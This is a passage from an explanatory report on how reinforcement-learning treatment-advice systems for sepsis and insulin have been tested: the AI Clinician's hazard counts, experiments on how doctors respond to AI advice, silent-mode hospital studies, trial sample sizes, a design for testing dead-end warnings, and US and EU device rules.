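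Across 984,269 time points, doctors made 21,489 unsafe decisions, and the AI Clinician would have made 20,079. The researchers then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision, which reduced the count to 18,929. That improvement is small given that the penalty directly targeted these decisions, and the researchers measured it on the training data. A separate filter that blocked doses in the situations where they were unsafe would have reduced the count to zero.

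Some of the doctors' "unsafe" decisions were probably reasonable. Patients whose low blood pressure went untreated tended to have lower SOFA scores and lactate, so doctors may have tolerated a low reading in someone who was otherwise fairly well. Doctors also sometimes raise blood pressure on purpose after a brain haemorrhage. The counts of unsafe decisions therefore don't prove that the AI Clinician is safer than doctors.

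Festor and colleagues also conclude that the penalty reduced performance only slightly, because the policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for doctors. If the scale still runs from −100 to +100, a value of 0 would mean that about half of the doctors' patients died, far more than the 13% in Raghu and colleagues' cohort from the same database. These estimates are too implausible to support the conclusion.

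A hazard check can rule a system out, and so can Ren and Liao's audit of how advice changes as a patient gets worse. But a policy could avoid all four hazards and still give most patients the wrong dose.

### How doctors respond to advice

Researchers can study doctors' reactions without risk by using invented or past cases. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors each to choose fluid and vasopressor doses for 16 patients presented on a computer. Depending on the case, a doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI Clinician's dose, or that dose with a list of the measurements that had influenced it most.

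The AI's advice changed fluid doses by an average of 90 mL per hour and vasopressor doses by 0.05 micrograms per kg per minute, in either direction. Adding the explanation made no real difference (85 mL and 0.05). Doctors who rated the explanations as useful didn't follow the advice more closely than others. On average, the doctors said they were fairly unlikely to use such a system (between 2 and 3 out of 5), yet it still influenced them. Developers therefore can't rely on questionnaires to measure a system's influence.

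The advice made doctors' doses more uniform when it recommended a lower dose than they would normally give, but less uniform when it recommended a higher one. Nobody knows the correct dose for these patients, so the experiment can't show whether the changes were improvements.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors would catch bad advice. Thirty-eight doctors worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients and chose doses before and after seeing the advice. The researchers had made up the advice, and for two of the six patients it was a dangerous dose.

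Doctors said they would stop 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations, so about 13 would have gone ahead. The figure in the study's abstract is 92%, which also counts doctors who didn't stop the advice but asked for a senior opinion. Doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, which would reduce the benefit of a system that gave good advice.

The researchers also measured how far doctors moved towards the advice, as a share of the gap between their first dose and the recommended one. A doctor who first chose 0.2, saw a recommendation of 0.6 and settled on 0.3 would score 0.25. Less reassuringly, this score didn't differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice, so doctors may reject a dangerous dose and still move towards it. Eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors showed that they looked at unsafe advice more than at safe advice, but didn't spend more time on the explanations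 or go back to the chart.

Doctors would probably catch fewer errors on a real ward. The unsafe doses in the experiment were extreme, and the doctors were not in a hurry. The researchers had also told them that the system had not yet been tested prospectively. A doctor who has seen months of sensible advice from the system may check its advice less carefully. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. Such overreliance is a reason not to treat the doctor's approval as a sufficient safeguard.

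### Silent mode and the AI Clinician's two hospital studies

In silent mode, a system runs on current patients but the treating staff don't see its advice. Developers can find out how often data are missing or late, whether current patients resemble those in the training records, and how often the advice would breach a hazard rule. Silent mode also prevents dead-end warnings from affecting the outcomes used to judge them. It can't show whether the advice helps, because nobody follows it.

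The AI Clinician's developers at Imperial College London registered two such studies, called XP1 and XP2:

| | XP1 (NCT05287477) | XP2 (NCT05748301) |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the advice | Doctors who aren't treating the patient | Doctors at the bedside |
| Planned size | 15 participants | 64 participants |
| Planned dates | March 2022 to August 2024 | February to June 2023 |
| Last registry update | October 2023 | February 2023 |
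| Status | Unknown | Unknown |

XP1 was to run in two hospital trusts in England. According to Syfrah (2022), a website that copies trial registrations, the evaluating doctors would choose doses before and after seeing the AI's dose, then rate the AI's dose on a scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". The original plan in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* also included a second stage, in which clinicians would see the AI's advice. According to the later registration, XP1 would use batches of patient data, so it could test the quality of the advice but not whether it would arrive in time.

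For XP2, the developers planned to run the system in real time on computers in four intensive-care units. Syfrah (2023) lists the questions for doctors, including whether they would change their prescription and whether they would intervene if the system gave the dose automatically. The study had no control group. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes it as preparation for a large randomized trial.

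Neither study appears to have published results, more than three years after XP2 was due to finish. The registrations give no reason, and an out-of-date entry doesn't show that the system failed. Without published results, though, nobody outside the team can tell from these studies whether it works.

Even if none of the 15 patients in XP1 had received dangerous advice, the true share of patients who would receive it could still have been as high as 18% (the upper 95% confidence limit). Both studies excluded patients with limits on their treatment and those whom doctors expected to die within 24 hours. These exclusions are sensible for a first test of dosing advice, but they leave out many of the patients whom a dead-end system would flag.

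### How far a small trial reaches

Research on insulin has gone further. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023), Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a system on the records of 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai. The system learned partly by imitating doctors and partly by trial and error on a model of how patients' glucose responds to insulin.

The system was first tested on past cases, where its doses differed from an expert panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior ones. Endocrinologists then reviewed its advice for 20 current patients. Finally, 16 patients received five days of treatment guided by the system, and their doctors adopted 90.2% of its recommendations.

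Average glucose in the final group fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol per litre between the first and last day. Time in the target range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%, and no patient had a severe episode of low glucose. The trial shows that doctors were willing to use the system and that it could guide treatment for several days without obvious serious harm.

The study doesn't show that the system caused the improvement. The patients were in hospital to get their glucose under control, and endocrinologists would probably have lowered it anyway. With only 16 patients, the true rate of severe low glucose could be as high as 17%. The high adoption rate is hard to interpret, because a system that imitates doctors will often recommend what they were already going to do.

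The next step is a comparison like the one in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (2025). Researchers randomly assigned 149 patients on ordinary wards to receive insulin doses set by a program or by senior doctors. Patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range with the program, compared with 73.6% with the doctors. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 2.7 percentage points worse to 8.0 better, so the program met the trial's standard of being at most 6 points worse. However, the program had learned to predict doses through supervised learning, not reinforcement learning.

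Insulin treatment is also much easier to test than sepsis treatment. Glucose responds within hours and can be measured with a meter, so 149 patients were enough for a useful result. Testing a sepsis treatment requires measuring survival, which takes thousands of patients.

### What exists in intensive care

No randomized trial of reinforcement-learning advice in intensive care seems to have been published by December 2026. Frost and Harris wrote this year that prospective trials are scarce, and their three examples concern insulin on ordinary wards, brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and incontinence after prostate surgery. In a table of clinical reinforcement-learning papers, Frost and colleagues repeatedly describe sepsis studies as "retrospective evaluation only".

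Researchers are planning trials of other kinds of AI. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* is a protocol for a study in which 350 clinicians will read cases and guess whether each treatment plan came from an AI or from the patient's real doctors. Their guesses will show whether the AI's plans look normal but won't show whether the plans are good. *Prospective Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Artificial Intelligence Model in Critical Care Outcomes* is a registered study of a chatbot's advice, with 1,000 planned participants. It had not begun recruiting when its entry was updated in December 2025.

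The closest randomized evidence is therefore still from trials of fixed rules, such as the vasopressin trial in the previous section.

### How many patients a trial would need

In the XP1 registration, the AI Clinician's developers estimate that it could lower mortality by 10% in relative terms. If 40% of patients would otherwise die, that means a fall to 36%. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs

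n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.40 × 0.60 + 0.36 × 0.64] / (0.40 − 0.36)² ≈ 2,300 patients.

This assumes that the researchers randomize each patient separately. But a doctor who learns from the advice for one patient may treat the next one the same way, even if the system is switched off for that patient. Researchers can avoid this by randomizing whole hospitals. Patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, though, so each one adds less information. The *intracluster correlation* measures this similarity. If it is 0.01 and each hospital contributes 200 patients, the required number rises by a factor of

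1 + (200 − 1) × 0.01 = 2.99,

to about 6,900 per arm, or 69 hospitals in total.

| True mortality with and without the system | Patients per arm, randomized individually | Patients per arm, randomized by hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 36% and 40% | 2,300 | 6,900 |
| 38% and 40% | 9,300 | 27,900 |

If doctors decline so much of the advice that only half the benefit remains, as in the second row, the trial needs four times as many patients.

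In this example, randomizing hospitals needs fewer patients than randomizing individuals only if learning between patients would remove more than about 42% of the difference between the arms. If it removed 30%, individual randomization would need about 4,700 patients per arm, compared with 6,900 for randomizing hospitals. Before choosing a design, researchers could run a pilot study to measure how much doctors learn from the advice.

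*Personalized Hemodynamic Resuscitation Targeting Capillary Refill Time in Early Septic Shock* describes a trial that ran for three years at 86 centres in 19 countries, with 720 patients in the tailored-treatment group. The vasopressin trial recruited far faster because the researchers built it into the hospitals' ordinary ordering system. Researchers could build a trial of treatment software into ordering systems in the same way.

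### What a trial measures when doctors can say no

If doctors may decline the advice, a trial measures the effect of *offering* it. This is the relevant effect for a hospital deciding whether to install the system, but it depends on both the quality of the advice and doctors' willingness to follow it. If mortality doesn't change, the advice may be useless, or doctors may have ignored it.

Comparing patients whose doctors accepted the advice with those whose doctors declined it brings back the confounding that randomization was meant to remove. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes such a comparison for TREWS, a sepsis alert, using more than 590,000 patient encounters. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on the alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. The review attributes this difference to responding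 to the alert, but clinicians may have responded faster when the diagnosis was clear and the patient was treatable, so nobody knows how much of the difference came from the faster response.

A better analysis keeps every patient in their assigned group. Suppose mortality is 1.5 percentage points lower when the system offers advice, and the advice changes treatment for 30% of patients. If the advice affects patients only through those changes, it lowers mortality among those 30% by 1.5 / 0.3 = 5 percentage points. To know which treatments changed, researchers need to know the doctor's plan before the advice appears. Asking for it takes time, so they could ask for only a random sample of decisions.

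Following recommendations more closely doesn't necessarily help patients. In *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, Boussina, Allison and Quintero (2026) randomized 66 emergency doctors. Half received feedback from a language model that read their patients' records and checked compliance with SEP-1, a US quality measure for sepsis care. Care met the standard for 82.9% of 180 patients in the feedback group and 70.1% of 121 in the control group, but deaths within 30 days didn't differ significantly between the groups.

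There are several possible reasons. The largest improvement was in the initial 30 mL per kg of fluid, which was incomplete for 1.7% of patients with feedback and 13.2% without. Boussina and colleagues point out that this item depends heavily on documentation, so part of the improvement may be in doctors' notes rather than their care. Some parts of the standard may also do little for patients. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, notes that the evidence for certain required elements is limited.

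The trial was also far too small to measure an effect on survival. Even if full compliance saved 5 in every 100 patients, raising it by 13 percentage points would lower mortality by only 0.65 points. At 20% mortality, a trial of this size has a margin of error of about 9 points. One physician who reviewed the trial worried that doctors knew their group and that this could have affected which patients they saw, which might explain the uneven numbers. The trial provides good evidence that feedback changes recorded compliance, but almost none about whether it improves or worsens survival.

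### A fair test of dead-end warnings

A trial of dead-end warnings has to allow for the possibility that they kill patients by persuading staff to give up. The following design would test for both benefit and harm:

1. Run the system silently on every patient. When it first flags someone, assign that patient at random to have the warning shown or hidden. Both groups then contain patients whom the system considers equally ill.
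2. When staff see a warning, ask a senior doctor to examine the patient promptly and look for something treatable, such as an undrained abscess or the wrong antibiotic.
3. Keep every treatment available. Staff shouldn't use the warning as a reason to limit treatment, and for the first 48 hours they shouldn't introduce new limits only because they expect the patient to die. Patients and families must remain free to refuse treatment.
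4. Record when anyone proposes limiting or stopping treatment, the reason, and whether the warning came up in the discussion.
5. Compare deaths among all flagged patients, including those whose treatment stopped. Leaving them out would hide the harm that the trial is looking for.

A trial that measures only mortality could miss harm caused by the warning. Suppose that, among 100 flagged patients, the warning leads doctors to save four who would have died, by finding a treatable problem, but also to withdraw life support from four who would have lived. Mortality would be the same with or without the warning, but the number of withdrawals would probably differ. A trial with about 1,100 patients per group would have 80% power to detect a rise in withdrawals from 20% to 25%.

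Detecting a benefit would take longer. In its MIMIC-IV test, the original dead-end method flagged 15% of patients, and 37% of those died. To detect a 10% relative reduction in that death rate, a trial would need about 2,600 flagged patients per group. Researchers would have to monitor around 35,000 patients to fill both groups.

Developers can also use the group with hidden warnings to check the flags' accuracy without the self-confirming effect described earlier, although doctors' own expectations could still influence when treatment stops.

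### When to stop a trial early

An independent committee normally reviews the results while a trial is running. If the committee stopped the trial as soon as a difference reached the usual 5% significance level, a system with no effect would have about a 14% chance of appearing to have one over five looks. Many committees therefore require much stronger evidence at the early looks, such as a p-value below 0.001. Halfway through the trial with 2,300 patients per arm, meeting that threshold would take a difference in mortality of almost 7 percentage points.

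A lower standard makes sense for harm, because the trial exposes patients to a new risk. A p-value of 0.01 would correspond to about 5 points at the same stage. A trial of dead-end warnings should have a separate rule for withdrawals of life support, and the committee should review these withdrawals early. If the system uses another patient's data or recommends a dose that breaches a hazard rule, staff should switch it off without waiting for statistics and keep it off until they know why.

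### Changes after launch

A successful trial shows that a system worked in certain hospitals at a certain time. Later, new guidelines may change how doctors treat sepsis, a laboratory may switch to a different test, or an update to the record system may alter a variable without anyone noticing. A system can also perform badly from the start in a new hospital. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that when outside researchers tested the widely used Epic Sepsis Model, it detected only 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

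The system also changes the records that its developers would use to update it. If doctors start following its advice, fewer patients will receive other treatments. Developers will then have less evidence about the alternatives, which will make any errors in the advice harder to find.

Hospitals could reduce both problems by continuing to hide the advice for a random tenth of patients. In a hospital group with 2,000 septic patients a year, that would leave 200 for comparison. After one year, the margin of error for mortality would be about 7 percentage points, too large to detect a modest harm that soon. But the comparison would show much sooner whether doctors were giving different doses or withdrawing treatment earlier, and the sample would grow each year.

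### US and EU rules

In the United States, software that recommends treatment is generally a medical device unless it meets all the conditions for an exemption in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Among other things, it must not analyse medical images or patterns in signals from monitoring equipment, and doctors must be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation. A neural network that calculates doses from continuous monitoring would have difficulty meeting either condition. The Food and Drug Administration also said in its 2022 guidance that doctors making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time for such a review. The agency revised its guidance in January 2026, but the conditions in the law still apply.

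A US trial of a device that poses a significant risk needs the FDA's approval before it starts. Developers can also ask the agency to approve certain future updates in advance, if they specify what will change and how they will test it. This would suit a system that needs occasional retraining, though the approval wouldn't cover every change the system might learn from new records.

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions is in risk class IIa by default, class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration, and class III, the strictest, if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that advises on vasopressor doses in septic shock would probably be in class III. An independent body must assess the device before it goes on sale.

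The EU's AI Act adds duties for medical devices that need such an assessment, including record-keeping, data quality and human oversight. It requires developers to help the people overseeing a system stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to a year.

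Regulators can allow a system to be sold without evidence that it saves lives. In the United States, for example, many devices reach the market because they are similar enough to one already on sale. A hospital considering a treatment-recommending system should therefore ask for the trial results as well as the approval.
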